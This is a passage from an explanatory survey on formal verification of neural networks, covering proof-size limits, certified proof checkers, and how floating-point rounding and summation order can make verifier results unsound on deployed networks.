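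*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proofs can become very large, since the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Better bookkeeping may not fix this in every case. Isac and colleagues point out that if every true property had a proof of polynomial size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and whether they are is a major open problem.

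The checker is also a program and may have bugs, but it is much simpler than a verifier because it only traverses the tree and adds up inequalities. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) made initial progress toward proving such a checker correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* later gave formal proofs, in the theorem prover Imandra, that a valid certificate for the linear constraints rules out a counterexample in the network.

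### When the deployed network differs

All these remedies concern the network as a function of real numbers. A deployed network computes in floating point, so its outputs differ slightly from that function. They can also differ from one machine to another, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In double precision, computed from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Processors and software libraries add a neuron's inputs in different orders, and on parallel hardware the order may change between runs.

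Floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's result in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradict the results of two verifiers and concluded that users had few options for getting sound results.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the network's real-number output, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed network might produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for interval arithmetic with careful rounding. The interval contains the real-number value of a sum, but adding the same terms in another order may give a floating-point result outside it.

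To test this, they modified a digit classifier so that its behavior depended on the numerical precision or the order of operations. The modified networks classified 98% of test images correctly in some environments and almost none in others. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tried, including versions of β-CROWN, missed the problem in at least two of the four types of network. An exact rational solver wouldn't have helped, because the property that the verifier proves is true of the network in real-number arithmetic.

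These networks were built to mislead, so the experiment shows what can happen when an attacker controls the weights, not how often ordinary networks are affected. If the weights are moderate, we can bound the rounding error for every possible order of addition. Suppose a neuron adds 784 products and a bias whose absolute values sum to 100. In standard single precision, the result is within 0.005 of the exact value, whatever the order. Later layers can amplify such errors, so we have to carry them through the network to bound the error in the output. If the real-number output is below its limit by more than this bound, the deployed output is also below the limit.

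Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment. If the hardware always uses the same precision and order of operations, bound propagation that follows the same steps gives bounds that contain the actual output. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

Later work has started to verify floating-point networks directly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses robustness guarantees for networks run in floating point. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a program and applies eight general software verifiers to 912 tasks. Without a special model of the math library, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave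 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones, all false alarms.
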